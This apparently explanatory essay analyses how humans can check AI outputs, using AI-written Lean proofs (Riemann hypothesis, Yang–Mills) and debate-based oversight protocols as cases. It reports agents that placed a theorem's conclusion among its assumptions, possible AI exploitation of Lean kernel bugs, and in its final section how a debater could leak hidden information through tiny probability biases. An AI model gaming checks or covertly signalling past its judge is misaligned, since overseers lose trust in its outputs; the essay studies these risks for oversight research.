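The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send each point of n-dimensional space to a point in the same space, using a polynomial formula for each new coordinate. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near a point, and wherever it isn't zero, the map has an inverse nearby. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has an inverse, which is also polynomial. Terence Tao states it this way in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog *What's new*.

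Work by the AI model Claude Fable led to a three-dimensional map that has no inverse even though its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Two calculations are enough to confirm this. The first is to work out the determinant from nine derivatives, where everything cancels except the constant. The second is to put two different points into the formulas, which give the same result for both. This would be impossible if the map had an inverse.

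Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short piece of computer algebra code that checks the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample in the proof language Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day as the announcement. Lean checks also appeared that day.

Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. A factor of RSA-2048 would be similar, since anyone could confirm it with one division. Every step of the calculation has to be right, so the sensitivity is maximal, but this does no harm with so few steps. The judge can check the whole output and doesn't need a structural parameter.

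Few results come in this form. One example can refute a general claim, but a proof has to cover every case.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it came with a four-page note and no paper. At one line a minute, a person working 250 eight-hour days a year would need about 145 years to read it.

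One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that the proof is correct. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs accept the proof.

Only the first of these needs human judgment. For the third, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two programs compared it with the theorem Alpöge had proved.

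The machine checks were quick. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that the checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, checked all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

Without such programs, a debate that halved the list of declarations each round would take 21 rounds, and the opponent would have to know which declaration was faulty. A program that checks every declaration needs no opponent, and an obfuscated argument can't get past it just because the flaw is hidden among a million sound steps.

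### Whether the checker can be trusted

This protection depends on the checking program. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, have allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks that until developers fix the remaining weaknesses, a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them to prove a false statement.

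*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the number of newly found kernel bugs spiked in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. The traditional defence is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner added a stronger defence by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert export of the Riemann proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

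Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. Aaronson noted on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The record is still short, six weeks after OpenAI's first large release of such results, but it is what one would expect if the checkers work.

### The size of the formal statement

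Once a machine has checked the proof, people still have to decide whether the theorem means what it should. This suggests another candidate parameter, the statement size of a formal theorem. Statement size is the number of lines in the statement and in all the definitions it relies on, except those in a library the judge already trusts.

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines. It means that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge's release also proves four related theorems, three of them about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to zeta. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines for all the statements together, or 24 with the list of axioms, and tests the effect of removing a clause.

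Without the exception for negative even numbers, the Riemann hypothesis would be false, because the zeta function is zero at −2. The first announced formal version left out the exception for s = 1, and two mathematicians pointed this out. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977. If that value had been 0, the formal statement without the exception would have been trivially false. Since it isn't 0, the exception makes no difference.

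A similar trap appears in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: a^n + b^n never equals c^n for whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

Mistakes like these make a statement false, so no valid proof of it can exist and someone will eventually notice. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof still passes. In the FormaTheoria project, for example, the agents put a theorem's conclusion among its assumptions.

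Statement sizes vary enormously. The last column assumes a reading speed of one line a minute:

| Statement | Lines in the AI-written proof | Lines behind the statement, beyond Mathlib's definitions | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems | 17.4 million | about 20 | 20 minutes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | not given | about 5,600 | 12 working days |
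| Hodge conjecture | no proof | over 10,000 | at least 21 working days |

The differences come mostly from what the library, Mathlib, already defines. It defines the zeta function, but not yet some of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry. It also lacks most of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups. The company Axiom has formalized a proof of the classification, and the file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter for the statement.

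The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and it calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof can rule out only some errors in the definitions. If they left out a group, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. If one of them were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than the real classification but still true, so the proof would pass.

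### A shorter proof of the same statement

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland puts its compact edition at about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original. Reading those would take about 160 working days instead of 145 years. (Line counts are a rough measure, since a compact edition may fit more on each line.)

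The rewriting shows that the argument an AI presents may not be the best one available. The first version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more than 200 times as long as the version produced five days later, so its length was a poor estimate of how long a proof has to be. A still shorter proof may exist.

The file that states the four related theorems is byte-for-byte identical in both releases. Statement size depends only on the conclusion, so it stays the same however long the argument is. Depth, width and sensitivity can change when an AI rearranges its argument.

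Even so, identical text may not mean the same thing in both releases, because they use different versions of Mathlib, which define some underlying concepts differently. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions agree but says nobody has formally checked whether the two versions are equivalent. Each definition depends on others, so the export of the statements alone contains 51,692 declarations, and a judge who reads only twenty lines is trusting the people who built and reviewed the rest.

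### When the AI also writes the statement

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, because experts had written and vetted the formal statement before the proof existed. OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, was a less favourable one. OpenAI proved that the theory's pure form, without matter, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, which concerns the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

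The written proof has 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, concentrated on the Lean version instead. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean version's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that it agreed with the written proof. Six days later they announced they would put the Lean proof online.

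In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues say that for a problem like this, the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

Lean couldn't have detected this problem, because a theorem that is too weak can still have a valid proof. The number of lines is also a poor measure of the work involved. Judging whether a definition captures a physical theory takes specialists, and they first had to work out the right test. For a lay judge, the statement would have been a leaf claim that looked simple but was hard to check.

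### Reading the paper instead

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also has a Lean version, but experts wanted to understand the paper. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find solutions even slightly better than those of the standard approximation methods. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes first impressions that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, texted on the evening of the release.

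Moshkovitz could not read the paper without AI help. It used earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results, and many citations were irrelevant or confusing. When Moshkovitz asked an AI model what a central component was supposed to guarantee, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

This is what a reader experiences when a proof has a large working set with missing dependencies. One expert's impressions from a single evening suggest that an AI doesn't automatically write arguments a person can follow, even when the proof is valid. Those impressions are not a measurement, and a better-organized paper might need a much smaller working set for the same proof. These difficulties don't affect the Lean check, because a program can look up any earlier claim.

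### What a valid proof leaves unchecked in a paper

The Unique Games paper was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% came with Lean code. According to the repository, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some results without a formal version could have issues, and three of those papers have since been retracted because of a sign error.

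Lean code attached to a paper may also prove something other than the headline result. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. The unformalized theorems may well be true, and OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a judge who assumed it did would have been wrong in about 13% of cases.

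This error is easy to catch because the judge only has to compare two statements. Other claims in a paper have no formal counterpart. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit the earlier work that the construction relies on. Only someone who knows the literature would notice that. The same goes for whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether the text explains it honestly.

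The formal part of a research paper can therefore be easy to check while the rest, which includes nearly everything in an empirical paper, is as hard to check as before.

### An objection from 1979

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that a proof becomes convincing through a social process, in which mathematicians read it, criticize it, generalize it and use it in their own work before the community believes the theorem. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this argument to OpenAI's release, which they call "industrial pollution". In their view, human attention is the scarce resource, and large numbers of unreadable proofs use it up. They name specification, regress and utility as three problems with automated proof.

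The Yang–Mills theorem shows that specification is a real problem. Reading statements also takes attention. At one line a minute, reading the statements of 290 formal theorems would take about 97 hours if each were 20 lines long, and more than 13 working years if each were 5,600 lines long.

A verified checker doesn't end the regress of who checks the checker, because people still have to trust set theory, the statement of what the checker guarantees, and the computer that runs it. But these are the same for every proof, so people can examine them once, with great care, and the effort doesn't grow with the number of proofs or their length.

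Whether a proof is useful is separate from whether it is true. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof, which will probably take years. Statement size measures the work of deciding whether to accept a conclusion, not the time needed to understand the ideas behind it. A judge who accepts a conclusion based on twenty lines may learn nothing about why it is true.

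How much this matters depends on the output. A mathematical theorem can't have side effects, so it is safe to accept one without understanding the proof. Accepting a plan of action is riskier, because it can achieve its stated goal and still do harm that the goal doesn't cover.

### Software

The proof libraries are also large AI-written programs, and they have the same problem. A valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives no assurance about what else the code does while it compiles. The Xena post describes putting Anthropic's 13 million lines for the theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before compiling them, because AI-written code could in theory delete every file on the machine.

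For some software, a short formal statement covers what matters. The guarantee that the Lean checker con-leche never accepts a false proof fits in one sentence, although the definitions behind it describe Lean's whole logic. People who accept that statement don't need to read the checker's code to trust its results.

Most programs have no formal specification. One for a payroll system would have to cover tax law, rounding rules and mid-month job changes, and could be as long as the program itself. The checker also wouldn't detect a requirement missing from the specification, such as keeping salaries private. The small treewidth of control-flow graphs doesn't help with writing a specification, because it concerns only the order in which statements run.

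### How statement size compares with the other parameters

Statement size comes closer than the other parameters to what oversight needs. It is easy to confirm because a program can list every definition that a statement relies on. Checking the proof takes machine time, but the number of human judgments depends only on the statement, its definitions and a fixed amount of trusted software, whether the proof has 76,000 lines or 17 million.

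Its basic limit is that the conclusion must have a formal statement and a machine must be able to check every step of the argument. The judge must also read every line of that statement, not a random sample, because a single wrong clause can change the meaning of the whole theorem. An AI that writes its own statement can make it subtly too weak. The safest remedy is for people to settle the statement before the AI starts work, as they had with the Riemann hypothesis.

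In the table, "measured" means someone has counted the value on actual outputs of that type, and "inferred" means the value follows from a theorem, a related measurement or the way the output is built.

| Parameter | Short counterexample | Machine-checked proof | Ordinary software | Research paper without a formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition depth | 1 or 2 levels (inferred) | 21 levels if a debate halves the list of declarations in the Riemann proof (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
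| Dependency width | Small (inferred) | At least 522 for Mathlib, where one declaration has that many premises (inferred) | Treewidth at most 7 for control flow (inferred), otherwise unknown | Unknown, but probably large if the text resembles the Unique Games paper (inferred) |
| Contested claims | At most a few (inferred) | A few, mostly about what the statement means (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
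| Sensitivity | Every step must hold (inferred) | Every step must hold (inferred) | Unknown | High for a mathematical proof (inferred), unknown for empirical work |
| Proof depth | Small (inferred) | 458 in FormaTheoria (measured), unknown for the Riemann proof | Does not apply | Unknown |
| Statement size | Small (inferred) | From 2 to about 5,600 lines (measured) | Small for a proof checker (inferred), otherwise unknown | No formal statement to measure |

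## What the oversight guarantees assume

Every published oversight guarantee requires some property of the argument to stay small, but nobody has measured most of these parameters for ordinary software or empirical research. Each guarantee includes completeness, which means that an honest AI with a correct answer can win, and soundness, which means that a wrong answer will lose, at least if the judge runs enough debates or checks. A large parameter value makes the judge reject good answers if only completeness depends on it, but can make the judge accept bad ones if soundness does.

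| Guarantee | What must be small | Does the theorem say so? | Which half needs it | If it is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | Number of rounds | Yes, at most polynomial | Both | The debate ends before it settles the question |
| 2018 debate | Work needed for perfect play | No, the debaters have unlimited computing power | Both | Good answers can lose and bad ones can win |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Length of the argument written out for people | Yes, at most polynomial | Both | The AI can't write it out, so good answers lose |
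| The same, with fuzzy judgments | K, how much the result magnifies small shifts in judgment | Yes | Both | The judge's work grows as K², and bad answers can win if the rules set K too low |
| Debate query complexity | Logarithm of the circuit's size | Yes | Both | The judge has to read more |
| Debate query complexity | Transcript length and the debaters' work | No | Both | Nobody can carry out the debate |
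| Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity ρ | Yes | Completeness | The judge rejects good answers |
| Prover-estimator debate | Branching number q | Yes, as a constant | Soundness | Bob may need too much computation, so bad answers can win |
| Sensitivity-based protocol | ρ at every split | Yes | Completeness | The judge rejects good answers |
| Sensitivity-based protocol | ρ^d, which sets the number of debates | Yes | Soundness | Bad answers get through if the judge runs too few debates |
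| Single-prover proofs | 1/ε, where the result survives a fraction ε of wrong answers | Yes | Soundness | The judge accepts bad answers or has to check almost everything |

### Rejecting good answers or accepting bad ones

The sensitivity-based protocol and single-prover proofs depend on closely related properties but fail in opposite directions. Suppose one step of the 1,024-step argument is false. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, if Alice lists all the steps in one split, Bob calculates from the rule that ρ is 1,024. If the limit is lower, Alice loses immediately, as she would even if every step were true.

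The protocol of Chen and colleagues assumes that the argument is robust. A judge who wrongly believes that the result would survive errors in 1% of the answers will make 200 random checks, which miss the false step about four times in five. The argument is robust only to error rates ε below 1/1,024, which would require more than 2,048 checks, twice the number of steps.

Prover-estimator debate also rejects arguments when it can't tell whether they are sound. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* concludes that it is therefore safe to use even without confidence that stable arguments exist, but the paper's theorem about training needs them for almost every question. Suppose that ρ = 4, d = 3, and training has settled into an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. The theorem then guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions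 correctly only if stability fails on at most one question in 25,600 and her ability to answer all the subclaims also fails on at most one in 25,600. These limits are so strict because the average reward for an honest win is only 1/256, so a few bad losses can cancel many wins.

Doubly-efficient debate also needs a sensitivity condition when judgments are probabilistic. The condition sets a limit, K, on how much the result can magnify a small shift in the steps' probabilities. If each of the 1,024 steps' chance of passing drops from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all of them pass falls by 64 percentage points. That is about 640 times the original shift, so K must be at least 640. Because the number of human answers grows as K², the published protocol would then need about 8 trillion answers instead of 20 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are most interested in the case where K is constant,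 and their method saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the argument's length. If the rules set K too low, a dishonest Alice can misstate many steps slightly while keeping each misstatement within the tolerance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads when they measure debate query complexity, so it can be low even for a debate that no real AI could carry out.

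The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues relies on an informal claim that long arguments are usually long only because they cover many subarguments, so that a single path through them is short. For questions where this is false, they want the judge to reward an AI that admits ignorance and can justify it. For example, if a game is too long to settle in a debate of 100 moves, one debater, Alice, can say so and then try to make the game last beyond move 100. If her opponent, Bob, wins sooner, he has shown that she was wrong. They also suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the last statements still change that opinion, the debate is too short.

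### Less visible assumptions

**Constant branching.** The standard example of low sensitivity is a vote among 99 studies. Prover-estimator debate needs a small branching number, but dividing the vote into smaller splits can raise the sensitivity, ρ. Suppose 66 of the 99 studies are favourable, 50 are enough, and Alice divides the 99 into nine groups of 11, each with at least seven favourable studies. She claims "at least seven" for every group, which guarantees 63. If two of these claims were false, the guarantee would fall to 49, so the top split has ρ = 9/2 = 4.5. In a group with exactly seven favourable studies, the claim depends on all seven, so ρ = 7. The product is 31.5, compared with 3.9 for a single split into 99 studies. A different grouping might give a lower product.

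**Both recursive protocols assume that an honest AI, Alice, can answer every subclaim.** She may know that an answer is right without being able to answer every question in a tree that supports it. A stable tree doesn't help her then, because she must also be able to answer the questions in it.

The guarantees assume **judges who are reliable at the leaves**, but a leaf can be short and still use unfamiliar words. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. If the debaters agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, a judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that the object is unique. They expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they say whether people can judge such steps well is an open empirical question. They also imagine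 a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. The theorem still holds, but real judges might make more mistakes.

**Judges can confirm that a split is valid.** Sampling finds false subclaims, but it can't find a bad rule for combining true ones. Li and colleagues therefore require a rule whose validity people can easily verify, which may reject correct splits that are hard to verify. They treat the rule as a simple program that everyone accepts before the debate. If no program can recognize a valid split of an ordinary-language claim, a person has to judge each split. A ten-level debate then takes eleven human judgments, ten about splits and one about a leaf, instead of one.

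### Why the parameters can't all be small

Even if all these assumptions hold, a large argument in which every step is needed can't have small values for all the parameters at once:

1. A tree with branching number q and depth d has at most q^d leaves. With q = 10 and d = 3, that is 1,000 leaves. If both numbers are small, the argument is small too.
2. A large argument therefore needs a large q or a large d. If q has to stay constant, d must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of leaves, N.
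3. A random search for a flaw can take up to ρ^d debates, so each extra level can multiply the work by ρ.
4. If every leaf is needed, halving gives ρ = 2 and d = log₂ N. Then ρ^d = N, and sampling saves nothing.

Choosing a different tree for the same leaves doesn't help, because Li and colleagues also prove their lower bound in terms of the sensitivity of the whole tree, however it is split. When any single false leaf overturns the conclusion, this sensitivity is N, and a checker that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 · N questions.

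For the 1,024 steps, that is 922 questions. The halving debate does worse if Bob has no idea which half contains the false step. Each debate then finds it with probability 1 in 1,024, so a 95% chance of finding it takes 3,067 debates. The judge rules on one step per debate, which adds up to about three times as many judgments as checking every step once.

Most real arguments probably mix necessary steps with accumulated evidence. For example, a tree with a million leaves might have six levels and ten subclaims per split. At an evidence level, seven of the ten subclaims hold and six are enough, which gives ρ = 7/2 = 3.5. At a level where all ten must hold, ρ is 10.

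| Levels where every subclaim is needed | Product of the sensitivities |
|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 1,838 |
| 1 of 6 | 5,252 |
| 3 of 6 | 42,875 |
| 6 of 6 | 1,000,000 |

The product is roughly the number of debates needed for a good chance of catching a lie. It falls quickly as evidence replaces necessary steps. In the best case, 1,838 leaf judgments at one a minute would take almost four eight-hour days. That may be acceptable for one important answer, but not for every answer in training.

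### Ways out

The argument above depends on four assumptions, each of which can be false: the flaw could be anywhere, all the leaf questions differ, only human judgment can settle them, and every leaf is needed.

Doubly-efficient debate assumes an opponent who can check everything. Li and colleagues point out that their tree could also use this method, which takes one human judgment but on the order of q^d computation. For 1,024 steps, that computation is trivial. So if an AI can write out and check an entire argument, the human workload can stay small even if every step is needed.

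But the opponent, Bob, has to predict the judge's answers very accurately. Suppose his predictions are wrong on one step in 1,000, at random. Among 1,024 steps, he will see about one false alarm besides the real error, so if he may dispute only one step, he picks the right one about 63% of the time. Among a million steps, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and his chance falls to 0.1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict human judgment, and ask whether approximate predictions could be enough.

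**Reused lemmas.** The lower bound doesn't apply when leaves repeat the same questions. The amount of judging then depends on the number of different claims, which can still be too large for people. Judging each of the 74,922 declarations behind the Bender–Suzuki theorem once, at one a minute, would take 156 eight-hour days.

**Machine checking.** A program can settle a leaf whose rules are known. If 1,000 of the 1,024 steps are calculations, people have to judge only the other 24 and can read them all. This doesn't help with steps that depend on human judgment. Li and colleagues note that the strongest results on interactive proofs come from opening the black box, but they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment in the same way.

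**Redundant evidence** helps less than it seems to when it supports the steps of a conjunction. Suppose Alice supports each of the 1,024 steps with 15 pieces of evidence, says that all of them are favourable, and lets a majority decide each step. If one step is false, at least eight of her 15,360 answers are lies. Checking one answer at random is then guaranteed only a 1 in 1,920 chance of finding a lie, compared with 1 in 1,024 without the extra evidence.

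Redundancy works better when many short arguments support the conclusion directly. If 99 studies agree and each depends on 20 necessary decisions, the product of the sensitivities is 1.98 × 20, or about 40, and it is still about 40 with 999 such studies. The work depends on the length of each argument and hardly at all on the number of arguments, provided the studies don't share a flaw that the judge can't see.

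### Whether training will favour arguments that are easy to check

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that an AI needs only one stable argument for a conclusion. Alice loses on average when she uses an unstable argument, so training should teach her to choose a stable one whenever she can find it.

There is some evidence that better arguments often exist. The rewritten Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was less than 1/200 as long as the version released five days earlier, and OpenAI's proofs left out many useful lemmas. However, these examples concern length, and a short proof still needs every step.

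Training also has to find the stable argument before it can reward it. With sensitivity ρ and depth d, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, which is about a million for ρ = 4 and d = 10. An AI whose first attempts have a much higher sensitivity might never find the stable argument, even if one exists.

The more serious objection is that some useful answers may have no stable argument. The same paper acknowledges that an AI may be able to split a problem into subclaims it can answer, but only in unstable ways. The protocol then rejects the argument, and training gives the AI no reason to prefer the correct answer.

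Claims that something is absent are likely examples. "This program contains no hidden backdoor" is false if there is a backdoor anywhere in it, and "this research project contains no misconduct" has the same form. An AI can support such claims with many tests, but it may know of a rare case that none of the tests cover.

The objection is weaker when the AI can change the output as well as the argument. It could write a program in a restricted language that rules out certain kinds of backdoor, or divide the program into parts that each have few permissions. The program's safety would then depend on fewer human judgments. Training that rewards outputs that are easy to check could encourage such designs, but it can't help with a contract or a scientific question whose content is already fixed.

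Irving and colleagues consider a related drawback, that AIs trained through debate may be less capable than AIs trained without it. They reply that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, and that waiting for AIs that can explain their answers would still bring most of the benefits if the delay is acceptable. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on what competitors do with AIs trained without debate.

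### How stability enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, the alignment team of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a sketch of one based on debate. The sketch covers an AI agent that does AI research inside an offline data centre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

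The sketch makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only in a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate that low during use.
4. An error rate that low can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim depends on stability. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent obfuscated arguments, and lists stability as a condition for the protocol to work. If a question has no stable argument, an honest answer may receive no more reward than a wrong one, so being near an equilibrium is not evidence that the answer is right. The sketch also assumes that if anyone could evaluate the full tree of subclaims, with a simulated human judge at every leaf, it would give the correct answer.

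Developers could notice some failures of stability by checking Alice's average payoff. In the theory of prover-estimator debate, this average stays below a known threshold if she can't find arguments that are both stable and made of subclaims she can answer. But the average can be above the threshold even when stability fails on a small group of questions, and those may be the important ones.

UK AISI proposes to run several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passes all of them. One suggested question is whether the paper contains any untrue claims. A single false claim changes the answer from "no" to "yes", so the most thorough check in the sketch uses a question with very high sensitivity. Requiring the paper to pass every debate also makes it more likely that a good paper will be rejected. If a good paper passed each debate 90% of the time, independently, it would pass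 all ten of ten debates only 35% of the time.

The sketch is limited to a setting in which a few mistakes do little harm. That makes it less important to catch every wrong answer, but it doesn't help an honest AI whose good work the protocol rejects. UK AISI lists two other conditions. The debaters must not deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward, and human judgments must be good enough to reward correct answers. The team doesn't think anyone could yet use this sketch to make a strong case for safety.

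### What else a debater can convey

Even if every condition holds and the verdict is correct, the winning AI may have had many ways to win, because it can choose which true claims to present, in what order and in what words. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study how an AI could use this freedom to pursue a second goal without reducing its chance of winning.

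One example uses doubly-efficient debate with fuzzy judgments. At each step, Alice states a probability, and the judge rules against her only if a disputed probability is off by more than a set tolerance. With K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Alice can raise her probabilities slightly if some hidden fact unrelated to the question is true, and lower them slightly if it is false. Each shift is too small to make her lose the debate.

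The information Alice reveals this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the bias, until the transcript has revealed the whole fact. An AI that halves its bias to be safer therefore needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. In this protocol, the number of rounds equals the number of steps in the argument, so a long argument gives Alice many rounds in which to reveal information, even if Bob never disputes a claim.

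The result shows what a debater could do, but it doesn't show that trained AIs do it. It also counts all the information available to the judge, including what the judge doesn't notice or understand. A judge who reads only 13 bits of a transcript can learn at most 13 bits from it. But people will go on to read the contract or research paper being debated, and an AI can choose the wording of that document just as freely.

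As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues add a check for discrepancies that persist over many rounds. The check makes a steady bias harder to maintain but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't guarantee that the transcript conveys nothing else. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* likewise leaves open how to stop debaters from hiding information in their subclaims. Limits on depth, width or sensitivity don't solve this problem, because many different arguments can satisfy the same limits.
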